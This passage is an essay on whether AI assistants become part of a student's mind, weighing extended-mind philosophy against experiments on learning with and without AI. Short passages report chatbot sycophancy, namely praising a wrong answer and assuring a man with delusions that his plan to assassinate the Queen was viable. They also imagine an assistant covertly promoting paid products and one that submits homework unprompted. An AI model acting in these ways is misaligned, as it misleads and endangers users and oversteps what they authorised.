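Users may also become less alert as assistants improve. Margondai and colleagues cite research showing that people who monitor a system that rarely fails get worse at it over time. In another study they cite, recruiters with a high-quality AI evaluated CVs less carefully and performed worse than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one. When radiologists received wrong suggestions about mammograms, supposedly from an AI, their accuracy fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45%. It fell less among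 more experienced radiologists, but it still fell.

Even when students notice an error, they may not trust the tutor much less. *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026) compared computer science students' reactions to tutors they took to be human or AI. Students thought less of a tutor who seemed to have made a mistake, but they usually explained it away or played it down, especially if the tutor admitted and corrected it. One AI tutor accepted a description of some code that was the opposite of the truth. The student later realised this, but called the mistake "expected" and put it down to AI having a poor memory. Only 14 participants commented on such problems, and they reacted to human and AI tutors in much the same way.

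### Dropping the condition

Another reply is that the extended mind thesis doesn't require automatic endorsement. In the same online discussion, the philosopher Kenneth Aizawa imagines Dotto, who always recalls people's names correctly but never trusts the names that come to mind. Dotto surely has memories of the names, so trust can't be necessary for memory. Aizawa meant this as an objection to Clark and Chalmers, but Chalmers replied that they had never said the four features were necessary. He added that lacking too many of them might still be a sign that something isn't a belief.

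Another philosopher, Daniel Weiskopf, suggests that Dotto remembers the names but doesn't believe them. Likewise, if Lena begins to doubt one of the rules on her list, the list still stores it for her, but it no longer records what she thinks.

Margondai and colleagues also give up automatic endorsement. They prefer José Hernández-Orallo and Karina Vold's idea of "AI extenders". They distinguish tools like Otto's notebook from adaptive ones that call for calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches how reliable the tool is.

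Dropping the trust condition removes one of Clark and Chalmers's reasons for not counting the Internet as part of most people's minds. More then depends on the other conditions, and the assistant's fresh answers do badly on those too, because Lena hasn't accepted them in the past and can't get them in a closed test. By Chalmers's standard, they fail too many conditions to be good candidates for her beliefs. Her saved list is a much better candidate, but the condition doesn't need to be dropped for it, because she already trusts it.

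### Earning trust one task at a time

Lena doesn't have to trust the assistant equally with everything. Clark and Chalmers allow that one person may store another's beliefs only in specific domains. In their example, a waiter might hold a regular customer's beliefs about which meals the customer likes best. Similarly, Lena might accept the assistant's arithmetic when it runs the calculation in code, but check its choice of statistical test and its explanation of the result.

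She would need a longer record than she might expect. Suppose the assistant is wrong 5% of the time on some kind of task. It would still get 20 answers in a row right about 36% of the time, so a run of 20 is weak evidence that the error rate is any lower. It would get 60 in a row right less than 5% of the time, so a run of 60 is fairly good evidence that the error rate is below 5%. This assumes that she can tell whether each answer was right and that no update changes the model in the meantime.

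Lena also has to recognise which kind of task she is facing. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) used descriptions to teach people where a model tended to fail, then tested whether they could predict its failures. Their predictions improved in 10 subjects but got worse in four, where they seem to have applied the descriptions to questions that didn't fit. A rule such as "trust the arithmetic but check the interpretation" could go wrong in the same way. "Find the probability that the fertiliser works" looks like a request for arithmetic, but the difficulty is in the interpretation.

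This is still the most promising of the replies, because it doesn't require Lena to accept everything or check everything. It also fits Shaw and Nave's finding that people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when they had a reason to be careful and learned the results. A tutor could measure Lena's progress by planting errors and counting how many she catches, as Margondai and colleagues recommend for organisations.

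In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), Clark says it is basic human nature to build "hybrid thinking systems" from biological and non-biological parts, and he invites people to rethink the threats and promises of AI in that light. If he is right, students will keep building AI into their thinking, so it makes more sense to help them form better habits of trust than to hope they won't trust AI at all. Those habits would be closer to calibrated trust than to Otto's automatic acceptance.

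### When Lena and the assistant are wrong together

An error can also start with Lena. Suppose she asks, "So there's a 95.3% chance that the fertiliser works?" and the assistant agrees. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for a model's tendency to go along with its user. *Who's the Leader?* (2025), a preliminary study of novices who used ChatGPT to debug machine learning code, warns that sycophancy can reinforce a novice's faulty understanding of a task, even when the novice is actively working on it.

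*EduWild* (2026), a study of chatbots that teachers had set up for their students, includes praise for wrong answers in its list of failures. In its example, a student writes that 7 × 8 = 54 and the chatbot replies with praise. It also lists the opposite failure, in which a chatbot rejects a valid proof because it differs from the model answer. *Beyond Correctness* (2025), a paper on AI feedback in statistics courses, cites earlier research showing that students find it harder to detect feedback that calls a wrong answer right. Unlike a student who disagrees with the feedback, one who has just read that she is right has no reason to look again.

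In *Hallucinating with AI*, the philosopher Lucy Osler (2025) uses distributed cognition to explain how such errors grow. She distinguishes false beliefs that an AI introduces from a user's own false beliefs that the AI affirms and elaborates. In both cases, she attributes the distortion to the whole process that spans the person and the AI. She also points out that a chatbot is both a tool for thinking and something like a conversational partner. Unlike Otto's notebook, which could only preserve a mistake, a chatbot can also affirm it.

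Osler compares this with a long-married couple recalling an event together, adding details and correcting or confirming each other's memories. If an assistant agrees too readily, Lena gets confirmation without correction. In Osler's main example, which is far more serious, Jaswant Singh Chail, who had a clinical diagnosis of delusions, told a companion chatbot about his plan to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II, and it assured him that the plan was viable. He later went to Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow. The case shows how far mutual reinforcement can go, but it doesn't show how often this happens to students.

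Lena's misreading could become entrenched if she saved it to her list. She would have consciously accepted it, it would be on the list for that reason, and she could open the list in seconds. If she then used the misreading regularly without checking it, it would meet all four coupling conditions, unlike most of the true explanations she has read from the assistant. The assistant might also draw on the list in later conversations and repeat the rule to her, which she could easily mistake for independent confirmation. She would be more likely to discover the mistake if she looked up p-values in a textbook, or started a conversation without access to the list and asked what a p of 0.047 means without suggesting an answer.

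## Deciding whether the assistant is a part, an aid or a second thinker

A rule on Lena's list can meet all four coupling conditions even when it is wrong. Even if everything else she gets from the assistant met them too, and all its work passed the parity test, some philosophers would still deny that the assistant was part of her mind. In their view, these tests show at most how closely she and the assistant are connected.

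### Connected to a thinker, or part of one?

Adams and Aizawa's *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* opens with a joke that asks why the pencil thought that 2 + 2 = 4. Clark's supposed answer is that it was coupled to the mathematician. Adams and Aizawa use the term coupling-constitution fallacy for the mistake of inferring that a thing is part of someone's thinking because it is connected to the thinker in some special way. The nerve cells that make a muscle contract are closely connected to it, but they aren't part of the muscle. Similarly, a person could carry a rock everywhere, use it often and trust it completely, and it still wouldn't be part of their memory. Adams and Aizawa conclude that whether a thing is part of thinking depends on the nature of the thing itself. The extended mind thesis therefore needs what they call a mark of the cognitive, an account of what makes a process cognitive.

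In a reply printed after their chapter, Clark answers with a parallel joke in which a nerve cell in a monkey's visual system thinks there is a spiral in front of it because it is coupled to the monkey. This is just as absurd, but only because a single nerve cell doesn't think, and it can still be part of a system that does. Clark says he and Chalmers meant coupling to explain how a notebook becomes part of Otto's cognitive system, not how it becomes a thinker itself. He adds that even a suitable part has to belong to one system and not another, and that it is hard to see what could settle this except some kind of connection.

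Clark's reply answers the pencil example but not the muscle example. Only some close connections make one thing part of another, so his case depends on whether the coupling conditions pick out the right ones. He thinks they do, because information that meets them is ready to guide action, as a belief is. Someone who doesn't think this role defines beliefs has no reason to agree. The charge of fallacy is more damaging to looser arguments, such as the appeal to ChatGPT's availability that Van de Mosselaer reported.

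### Meaning that needs no interpreter

Adams and Aizawa propose their own mark of the cognitive. They hold that thinking consists of certain kinds of causal process involving underived content. The content of a symbol or a thought is what it means or is about. Words, stop signs and fuel gauges have derived content, because social convention gives them their meaning. A thought about a tree has underived content, because it is about the tree without any such convention.

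They think that brains don't work by convention because nobody can pick out a pattern of activity in someone's brain and agree with others that it will mean a particular restaurant. A community can decide that a yellow flag will mean surrender because everyone can see which flag they are talking about. The sentences in Otto's notebook and the rules on Lena's list also depend on conventions, those of English.

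In *Memento's Revenge*, Clark doubts that there is a clear distinction here, but he argues that the notebook could count even if there is one. He first imagines someone solving a problem by picturing overlapping circles that stand for sets. The overlap gets its meaning from convention, yet picturing the circles is surely part of the person's thinking. Adams and Aizawa reply that the convention only explains how people came to have such images. Nobody would picture cars if nobody had invented them, but a mental image of a car still doesn't get its meaning from convention. This seems right, and Clark later calls the circles his weaker example.

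Clark's better example concerns Martians whose brains store pictures of printed pages, which they can call up and read later. The stored words have only conventional meaning, but we would count the pictures as part of a Martian's memory even before the Martian read them. Clark complains that Adams and Aizawa never answer this. He also argues that a requirement on a whole system need not apply to each of its parts. Even if only conscious beings could think, it wouldn't follow that every part of a thinking being had to be conscious. Likewise, the system made up of Otto and his notebook has plenty of underived content because it includes Otto's brain.

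The Martian's stored pages are inside its brain, so it would be hard to believe that they play no part in thinking until the Martian reads them, though Adams and Aizawa could insist on this. Clark therefore has the stronger argument about the notebook. Adams and Aizawa defended their position again in *The value of cognitivism in thinking about extended cognition* (2010).

Another of Clark's critics, Terry Dartnall, raises a problem closer to Lena's. If a chip in his head gave him access to a treatise on nuclear physics, he wouldn't thereby know any nuclear physics, and the text might even be in a language he couldn't read. Clark replies that people can learn a Latin text by heart without understanding it, and that we count this as some kind of knowledge. The reply may save the extended mind thesis, but it does little to reassure a tutor, because a student who can recite the text hasn't learned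 Latin. Lena could likewise store a perfect explanation of p-values without understanding it.

It is harder to judge whether an AI assistant has underived content. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2025), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, compare such systems to road signs. A stop sign doesn't understand English, and its purpose comes from the people who put it there. An AI that designed new arrangements of signs from traffic data would still get its purposes from people, although it could produce signs that nobody had planned. On this account, everything the assistant writes has derived content. But Adams and Aizawa's point about brains partly applies to the assistant too. No community agreed that a certain pattern of numbers inside the model would stand for a standard deviation, because the pattern arose in training. If such patterns did have underived content,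 the assistant would meet a condition that Otto's notebook fails. It might then be doing some thinking of its own, but that wouldn't make it part of Lena's thinking.

### What brains and tools have in common

Adams and Aizawa also object that science sorts things by their underlying causes, and that brains and tools have too little in common to form one subject. The differences Rupert finds between memory and notebooks support this. Clark replies that nobody can tell without research which regularities scientists will find. Geochemistry, for example, combines chemistry and geology even though the two use different methods. He also suspects that the brain's own processes differ from one another as much as they differ from outside ones. For example, conscious sight and the unconscious use of vision to guide a hand may involve quite different computations.

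Adams and Aizawa answer that a brain contains a limited range of mechanisms, but people can make tools out of anything. They ask what principles string, rocks and DVD players share. They add that brains can process language and recognise faces in varied conditions, while computers, phones and other devices can't, which suggests that devices process information differently from brains.

That last piece of evidence is out of date, since Lena's assistant processes language. Their conclusion may survive, because the assistant could still do so by principles very unlike the brain's. But they present that conclusion as a claim about what the evidence currently shows, so anyone who wants to apply it to an AI assistant now has to compare how the assistant and the brain work, rather than only pointing to what machines can't do.

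### The cheaper explanation

Supporters of the embedded view don't need to settle what the mark of the cognitive is. They need only argue that their account explains the same facts while revising less of our existing view of the mind. Rupert already had this conservatism on his side, and *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition* adds a dilemma about whether belief requires past endorsement. Otto can easily telephone directory enquiries at any time, and he accepts whatever number the operator gives him. If past endorsement isn't required, Otto seems to have a correct belief about the telephone number of everyone in the directory, which is absurd. If it is required, what counts as his belief depends on an act of conscious acceptance inside his head. Rupert thinks it is then more natural to say that Otto's mind uses the notebook than that the notebook is part of his mind.

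An AI assistant resembles an operator who takes questions on every subject. If past endorsement isn't required, Lena would already believe the answer to any statistics question she could ask the assistant, as long as she trusts it. Clark's three conditions in *Memento's Revenge* leave out past endorsement, so he faces the absurd half of the dilemma. He says mobile access to Google would fail his conditions because people don't automatically accept what they find. That doesn't exclude Otto's operator, since Otto does accept what the operator tells him.

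Clark comes closer to answering the other half when he responds to Keith Butler, who argued that outside resources can't be part of the mind because the brain always makes the final decision. Clark points out that by this standard, if only the frontal lobes made final decisions, they alone would be the mind. Inga's stored memories don't make decisions either, but they are part of her mind. This is a good reply to Butler, and it shows that Rupert can't exclude the notebook merely because something else makes the decisions.

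It doesn't show that the extended view explains more. To argue that it does, Clark returns to the claim that mentioning the notebook every time we explain what Otto does adds an unnecessary step, since Otto uses it as unreflectively as Inga uses her memory.

Lena's use of the assistant is often different. Suppose she reports a 95.3% chance that the fertiliser works, and her tutor asks why. "She believed it" is true but unhelpful. "The assistant told her" explains where the mistake came from and why she made it this week and not last week. Because the extra step adds to the explanation here, the embedded view explains fresh replies better. Her saved list is closer to Otto's notebook. If she opens it out of habit and follows it, both views explain what she does about equally well, and the choice between them depends on how much weight conservatism deserves.

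### A channel that others can tamper with

Kim Sterelny, a philosopher who studies how people build tools for thinking, gives a different reason for not counting tools as part of the mind. As Clark reports the argument, the parts of a body have evolved to cooperate, so signals between them rarely need checking. Signals from outside need more checking because they come from a space shared with other creatures, some of which gain by deceiving. A cat crossing a lawn, for example, stops and looks carefully before trusting a path that seems safe. People who store information in this shared space need similar defences, so Sterelny thinks that such tools increase the load on the brain. Parsell (2005), in *The cognitive cost of extending an evolutionary mind into the environment*, is persuaded by Sterelny's case against Clark's condition of automatic endorsement.

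Clark replies that people often don't guard against deception at all, and he takes low defences as a sign that a channel works like an internal one. Viewers of a short film clip, for example, can miss a major change to the scene while they attend to something else. He thinks this happens because the brain treats the scene as a reliable store that it can consult when necessary. If Otto began to suspect that someone was altering his notebook, and started double-checking it, the notebook would stop being part of his mind. People can also become wary of their own thoughts, for example if they suspect that aliens are inserting thoughts into their heads.

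This is plausible for a private notebook that nobody has a motive to alter. But an AI assistant belongs to a company, which may have such a motive. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo imagine a diner who can't decide on a wine. A pair of AI glasses recommends one that suits the diner's tastes and the meal, but does so because the winemaker has paid for promotion. The same could happen with a writing assistant, they suggest, if it recommended references from universities that had bought a marketing package. A student who never suspected this would have low defences, so by Clark's sign her credulity would count in favour of treating the assistant as part of her mind. Clark can reply that what matters is how vulnerable a channel normally is, and that Otto's link to his notebook may be secure enough. Whether Lena's assistant is secure enough depends largely on decisions she can't see.

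Sterelny's later position is milder. In *Minds* (2010), he writes that people reshape their surroundings to support intelligent action, and that extended minds are limiting cases of this support. He calls the extended-mind view "not false" but finds it the less helpful of the two frameworks. Someone who agrees can study how well an assistant supports Lena without first deciding whether it is part of her mind.

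### Can another thinker be part of a mind?

Unlike a notebook, the assistant reasons when it chooses tests and draws conclusions. It may therefore be a second thinker whom Lena consults, as she might consult a friend on her course. On Clark and Chalmers's view, it could still be part of her mind. They see no reason in principle why one person's mental states couldn't be partly made up of another's, but they require a high degree of trust, reliance and accessibility.

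Their real-life example is the basketball coach John Wooden, who rarely remembered names and relied on his wife, Nell, who rarely forgot them. They attended 36 college championship finals weekends in a row, where she recognised people for him in the crowded lobbies. Besides the waiter who knows a customer's favourite meals, Clark and Chalmers mention a secretary, an accountant and a collaborator. Clark later stresses that such cases are rare, because people usually examine what others tell them before accepting it.

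"Part" and "second thinker" are therefore compatible descriptions on this view. But Nell Wooden and the waiter mainly store information. The waiter remembers what the customer likes but doesn't work out what the customer ought to like. These examples support treating the assistant as the keeper of Lena's rules more than treating its reasoning as hers. A better model for reasoning is the group brainstorming around a table that Clark and Chalmers mention when they discuss how language extends thinking. Lena's exchanges with the assistant resemble this when each builds on what the other has just written, but hardly at all when she pastes in an exercise and waits.

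Gertler raises a difficulty about helpers that act. Suppose Otto programs a robot to carry the information in his notebook, go with him to the museum and remind him where he is going. If that information is among his beliefs, and beliefs can cause behaviour directly, then the robot's movements seem to be Otto's behaviour. Even if behaviour has to involve his own body, the robot might hit his knee and make his leg shoot out, and this would, strangely, count as something Otto did.

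Assistants that act unprompted make the example less far-fetched. If Lena's assistant completed an exercise overnight from her saved rules and submitted it before she woke up, few people would say that she had handed in her homework. An account of extended minds that includes AI needs a way to exclude this case, and the coupling conditions don't obviously provide one.

### AI extenders

Hernández-Orallo and Vold, in *AI Extenders* (2019), distinguish a cognitive extender from a second thinker by how independently the system works. They define a cognitive extender as something outside the person that is coupled to them, enables or improves their thinking, and provides no benefit once it is removed. Removing it sometimes leaves the person less capable than they were before using it, because their own skill has declined in the meantime. An AI extender is a cognitive extender that uses AI. They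 accept Clark and Chalmers's extended mind thesis but add that an extender can give people abilities that no brain has.

Hernández-Orallo and Vold use translation as an example. Someone who gives a novel to a translation system and simply takes the result has outsourced the job. Someone who studies the result and learns new ways of translating has internalised part of what the system does. A third user falls between these two. This user knows something of both languages, leaves the easy passages to the system, and notices and corrects its mistakes. Together, the user and the system may translate much better than either could alone. Hernández-Orallo and Vold call this extension. They say the system's lack of autonomy is crucial, because a system that pursued the task independently would be a collaborator.

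The same distinctions apply to a single evening of statistics:

| Relationship | What happens with the t-test | What Lena can do when the assistant is closed |
|---|---|---|
| Outsourcing | She pastes in the exercise and takes the answer | Whatever she could do before |
| Collaboration | The assistant plans and runs one part of the analysis, and she does another | Her own part |
| Extension | She decides each step, uses the assistant to carry some of them out and corrects the results | The steps she did herself, unless she has lost practice |
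| Internalisation | She studies its method until she can use it herself | The whole test |

Lena could have all four relationships with the same assistant within an hour, so it makes more sense to call a particular use an extension than to call the product an extender. The more an assistant does without instructions, the fewer of its uses will count as extensions.

The definition also puts extension at odds with learning. Once Lena has internalised a rule, she no longer needs the assistant for it, so the assistant no longer extends her in that respect. By Smart and colleagues' reasoning about Inga's notebook, however, a rule Lena could have recalled might still be part of her thinking when she looks it up and follows it. If a course aims at internalisation, successful extension is at best a step towards that goal.

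### When the assistant helps to form the intention

So far, Lena has known what she wanted and the assistant has helped her get it. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo consider cases where a system also affects what the person wants to do or say. They imagine a speaker who is about to criticise the philosopher Gilles Deleuze's writing and can't find the word. A colleague suggests "abstruse", and the speaker adopts it and finishes the sentence. The speaker already had the opinion but couldn't complete it without help. An AI that suggests words as someone writes can do the same many times on a page.

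They call this midtended cognition because it lies between intention, which comes from within, and extension. It occurs when a system's contributions become part of how a person intentionally creates something, and the person still feels to some extent like its author. They compare ordinary creative work to pottery, where the form emerges as the potter's hands meet the clay. In this comparison, generative AI is like clay that begins to shape itself by predicting how the potter's hands will move.

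Two dimensions separate midtention from other uses of AI. Depth is how finely the contributions of person and system are interwoven. Exchanging whole texts or paragraphs is a conversation, while midtention starts at the level of single words or even letters. By this standard, most of Lena's exchanges with the assistant are conversations. Width is how much information the system uses, from the last word typed to everything the person has ever written or read.

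Midtention would begin if Lena wrote her conclusion in an editor that completed her sentences. Suppose she types "The data provide", accepts the editor's suggestion of "strong", and adds "evidence of a difference". That overstates the evidence, since p is 0.047. Lena may have had no view about the strength of the evidence until she saw the word, but now she has one that feels like her own.

Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo argue that older theories miss such cases. In the standard examples of the extended mind, only the person produces anything purposeful, while theories of social thinking assume two agents with their own purposes, and Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo deny that an AI has any. Their account describes Lena's sentence better than "part", "aid" or "second thinker" does. But it rests on imagined examples, and because it relies on a sense of authorship, it is a poor test of what a student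 contributed. They acknowledge that people may adopt a suggestion because they are lazy or fear that their own work is worse than the AI's, and that feeling like the author doesn't guarantee that the work is authentically one's own. A better way for Lena's tutor to find out whether she meant "strong" would be to ask her why the evidence is strong.

### Which decisions depend on the answer?

A teacher can make most decisions about Lena without settling these disputes, because few of those decisions require a theory of where her mind ends.

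| Decision | Does it depend on whether the assistant is a part or an aid? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Which skills students must learn to use unaided | No | This depends on the aims of the course |
| Whether Lena can choose a statistical test alone | No | She can try it with the assistant closed |
| Whether to teach students to check replies | No | A wrong reply misleads her on either view |
| Whether she broke a rule about AI | No, if the rule names the permitted uses | Her tutor needs to know what she did |
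| Whether to allow the assistant in an examination | Mostly no | The main question is what the examination measures, but an objection that a ban harms her mind does depend on the answer |
| Whether to ask for her chat log and saved notes | Partly | She has a claim to privacy either way, and a stronger one if the notes are part of her mind |
| Whether a joint product is her own work | Partly | Extension suggests that it is hers, and collaboration that it is shared |
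| Whether she believes the rules on her list while it is closed | Yes | On the embedded view, she believes only those she remembers |
| Whether deleting her list damages her mind or only her property | Yes | Only a part of her mind can be damaged in the first way |

The privacy and authorship rows draw on Hernández-Orallo and Vold, who think that privacy should cover every element of an extended mind and that an extended person should own what they create. A university can act before either point is settled, by asking only for the part of a chat log that concerns the assignment and requiring students to declare what the assistant contributed. A reviewer of the collection *Extended Epistemology* suggests that credit may work very differently in education from elsewhere. If so, Lena's tutor could refuse her full marks for an analysis that an employer would accept as her work.

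## Measuring what the student can do with the assistant and without it

Lena's tutor can find out what she can do alone by closing the assistant and giving her a new problem. The result is harder to interpret. If she does worse than with the assistant open, she may have learned less than she should have, or the assistant may simply have been useful.

Salomon, Perkins and Globerson (1991), in *Partners in Cognition*, distinguish effects *with* a technology, which occur while someone works in partnership with it, from effects *of* a technology, which remain when the person works away from it. *Novel Constructivist Learning Environments and Novel Technologies* gives the example of a metronome, which can help a pianist play more rhythmically while it is ticking, though the pianist may or may not keep better time afterwards. Salomon, in *Cognitive Effects With and Of Computer Technology*, describes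 effects of a technology as "durable and generalizable" residues, so a student who solves a nearly identical problem ten minutes later has given only weak evidence of them.

In Lena's case, the effect with the assistant is what it adds to her work while she has it. The effect of the assistant is how months of using it have changed her performance without it, possibly for the worse. Salomon and his co-authors argue that both effects depend on how mindfully a person engages with the technology. If they are right, the same assistant could leave one student better at statistics and another worse.

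### The student and the notebook as one learner

One of the three, David Perkins, later asked in *Person-plus* (Perkins, 1993) whether unassisted performance deserves its special status. He imagines a student on a medieval history course who has kept careful notes about 1066. Under most theories of learning, only what is in the student's head counts. Perkins calls the student without resources the person-solo, and the student with the notebook the person-plus. He suggests that the person-plus has learned something too, and that part of this learning is in the notebook.

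According to his equivalent access hypothesis, thinking and learning in this larger unit depend on how accessible the knowledge is, not on whether it is inside or outside the head. He argues that anyone comparing a notebook with a good memory should look at what each allows the student to do, though he doesn't claim that the two work in the same way. By this reasoning, Lena and her list have together learned all 12 rules, even if she can recall only nine.

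Perkins divides access into four parts: what knowledge is available, how it is represented, how readily the person can retrieve it, and how well the system supports building something new from it. An AI assistant does very well on the first two. It covers far more statistics than Lena's textbook and can present the same idea as a formula, a plot or a plain explanation. It can also explain how statisticians justify their conclusions, which is the kind of knowledge Perkins found missing from many textbooks.

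Retrieval is less certain. Perkins describes "inert knowledge", which students can produce in a quiz but don't think of when they need it. Much of what the assistant could tell Lena is inert in a similar way. Unless the assistant brings up unequal variation, she will hear about it only if she knows enough to ask.

An assistant differs most from a notebook when a student has to build something new. Perkins's examples include scratch pads, calculators and design programs, which help an engineer who still has to design the bridge. An assistant can produce the whole analysis, so Lena may get very little practice in making one while having excellent access to finished analyses.

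Perkins himself makes an exception to equivalent access. He thinks people should keep most higher-order knowledge, such as strategies for solving problems and standards for justifying a claim, in their own heads, because they use it almost continuously in complex work, it changes little, it is compact, and they need it everywhere. An assistant on a phone weakens the last reason, since Lena can carry it to most places. But the first reason still holds, because she can look up a formula when she needs one but can't constantly stop to ask the assistant which questions to consider.

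He is also concerned about who makes the decisions. Learners often benefit from handing some decisions to a teacher or a program, as long as they get them back later. He says that in much of education they never do. Teachers choose nearly all the problems, which he suggests is why students fail to spot uses for what they have learned. An assistant that always chooses the statistical test could have the same effect.

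Perkins also rejects what he calls the fingertip effect, the belief that people will automatically make good use of any support within reach. Students with word processors mostly used them to correct spelling and style, although they could also have reorganised whole essays. A student might therefore learn very little from an AI assistant, even one that can explain everything.

### Taking the assistant away

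The most useful experiments randomly give some people an assistant and then test everyone without it. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, reports one run at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. In each of four 90-minute mathematics sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the pupils practised and then took an exam without books or laptops. During practice, some classes had only their books and notes, some had a plain GPT-4 chatbot, and some had a tutoring version that gave hints rather than full solutions. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem.

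Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied programmers, mostly freelance or professional developers, who had never used a particular Python library. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with the library, and half of them had an AI assistant that could write all the code. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, published the average scores in a summary of the study.

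In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) recruited American adults online for two experiments on fractions and one on reading comprehension. Some participants had a GPT-5 assistant for most of the problems. They then lost access to it, and everyone had to solve three more problems without it.

| Experiment | People analysed | Result while one group had AI | Later score without AI: AI group | Later score without AI: comparison group |
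|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, plain chatbot | 839 pupils across all three groups | 42%, against 28% with books and notes | 27% | 32% |
| Bastani and colleagues, tutoring version | The same 839 | 65%, against 28% with books and notes | 32% | 32% |
| Shen and Tamkin | 52 programmers | No clear difference in speed; all 26 finished, against 22 of 26 | 50% | 67% |
| Liu and colleagues, first fractions experiment | 305 adults | More problems solved with AI | 57% | 74% |
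| Liu and colleagues, second fractions experiment | 585 adults | More problems solved with AI | 71% | 77% |
| Liu and colleagues, reading | 168 adults | More problems solved with AI | 76% | 89% |

Two of these papers report a loss of 17%, but they mean different things by it. In Turkey, pupils who had used the plain chatbot scored 5.4 points out of 100 lower than the comparison group, and 5.4 is 17% of that group's 32 points. The programmers' averages differed by 17 percentage points, which is a quarter of the comparison group's score. (Shen and Tamkin also give the gap as 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz, which comes to about 15 percentage points.)

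The Turkish estimate has a standard error of 2.2 points, so the true loss could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 point to 10. The tutoring version more than doubled practice scores, but its users did no better in the exam than pupils with books and notes. It seems to have prevented the loss without adding to what they learned.

The loss measured in the first fractions experiment is probably too large. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but a weak participant who had the assistant could pass by copying its answers. In the second experiment, they based exclusions on a short test that everyone took before the assistant was available, and the gap shrank from 17 points to 6.

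Liu and colleagues also recorded how often people gave up on a problem by skipping it, although wrong answers carried no penalty. In the first fractions experiment, people who had lost the assistant skipped 20% of the final problems, compared with 11% in the other group. The figures for reading were 8% and 1%. In the second fractions experiment they were 10% and 7%, a difference that chance could easily explain. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take. But their participants were paid the same whether they were right or wrong, so they had less reason to keep trying than Lena has on a graded course.

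It is also hard to be sure that a test is unassisted. In Shen and Tamkin's first two trial runs, about 35% and 25% of the people they had told not to use AI used it anyway. The researchers switched to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. Liu and colleagues asked their participants not to use AI, but some may have ignored the request.

### Results that point the other way

Not every experiment finds a loss. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a survey of such work, describes a trial at the Technical University of Munich in which 452 programming students did a 90-minute Java exercise with ChatGPT, a tutoring chatbot or no AI. Both AI groups did better on the exercise. On a supervised test without AI, there was almost no difference between the groups among the 275 students in the analysis. The ChatGPT group gained 0.01 standard deviations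 less than the students who had no AI, and the tutoring group gained 0.07 less, so the tutoring chatbot showed no advantage over ChatGPT.

*ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports that, among 274 people studying mathematics, those who received help written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, compared with 1.85% for those who received no help. The comparison group probably explains part of this gain, because it is easier to improve on no help than on a textbook. By contrast, the Turkish pupils without AI had their books and notes, and Liu and colleagues showed everyone the correct solution after a wrong answer.

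Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, can mislead if they mix assisted with unassisted performance. *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI* (2026) criticises one that set out to study learning but reported academic performance, which can rise simply because students have help. The meta-analysis covered 69 studies and found an effect of 0.7 standard deviations, enough to put the average student with AI ahead of about 76% of students without it. In another study the paper discusses, AI helped undergraduates give better feedback to their peers, but the improvement diminished once they no longer had the AI.

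*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) combines ten studies of programming students and finds an average effect on learning of 0.14 standard deviations. The plausible range runs from a loss of 0.18 to a gain of 0.47, so the average effect could be harmful, helpful or close to zero. Results varied widely between studies, and the paper suggests that they may depend on whether students still had AI during the test.

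Most of these experiments used models far weaker than the best ones of late 2026. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, found no significant difference in outcomes between ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4. This is only limited reassurance that the results still hold after the much larger improvements since then. A stronger model gives better explanations, but it also makes copying more rewarding, because the copied answer is more often right.

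### Does the effect last?

Every test in the table took place in the same session as the practice. Such a test can miss forgetting, and people may still be annoyed at losing the assistant when they take it. Liu and colleagues say they don't know whether the losses they found would persist for hours or days. They cite a randomised trial by Barcaui (2025) that found lasting losses among undergraduates after coursework with AI.

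*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) covers a much longer period, using millions of interactions on a commercial mathematics platform from the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release. It concludes that generative AI reduced both the time students spent on problems and the knowledge they built. Students were not assigned to use or avoid AI, so the study inferred its influence from differences between problems more and less susceptible to it, and between supervised and unsupervised work. The result shows that the concern extends beyond short experiments, but it is weaker evidence about cause than a randomised trial would be.

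In *Your brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Kosmyna and colleagues measured brain activity in people writing essays. Liu and colleagues list the paper among studies limited by small samples, but a larger sample would still leave the results hard to interpret. Cognitive offloading should reduce brain activity while an assistant does part of the work, and using a calculator might do the same. Lower activity during the task doesn't show whether someone could write the essay alone next week.

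There is still a case for such measurements. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of generative artificial intelligence on cognitive effort and task performance*, argue that a test without AI captures what people have learned but not how they learned it. They planned to track pupil size and blood flow in the brain while 160 university students wrote an essay with or without ChatGPT. These measurements could help explain a gap in later scores, but researchers would still need the scores.

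### What separates gains from losses

The Turkish trial offers some evidence about why the plain chatbot did harm. Bastani and colleagues asked it ten times for the answer to each of the 57 practice problems, and it was right only 51% of the time. Its mistakes lowered pupils' practice scores, and its arithmetic errors, which pupils should have been able to catch, did so about as much as its errors of logic. If pupils had studied the faulty solutions, the errors of logic should also have lowered their scores on the matching exam problems, but the researchers found no clear sign of this. Both findings suggest that pupils were copying answers without following the working, as does the message they sent most often, "What is the answer?"

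The researchers instructed the tutoring version to hold back help until pupils had shown their work and said where they were stuck. It then gave the smallest useful hint. It also had the correct solution and a list of common mistakes from the teachers, so it seldom misled pupils. Because the researchers introduced all these changes together, the trial can't show how much each one helped.

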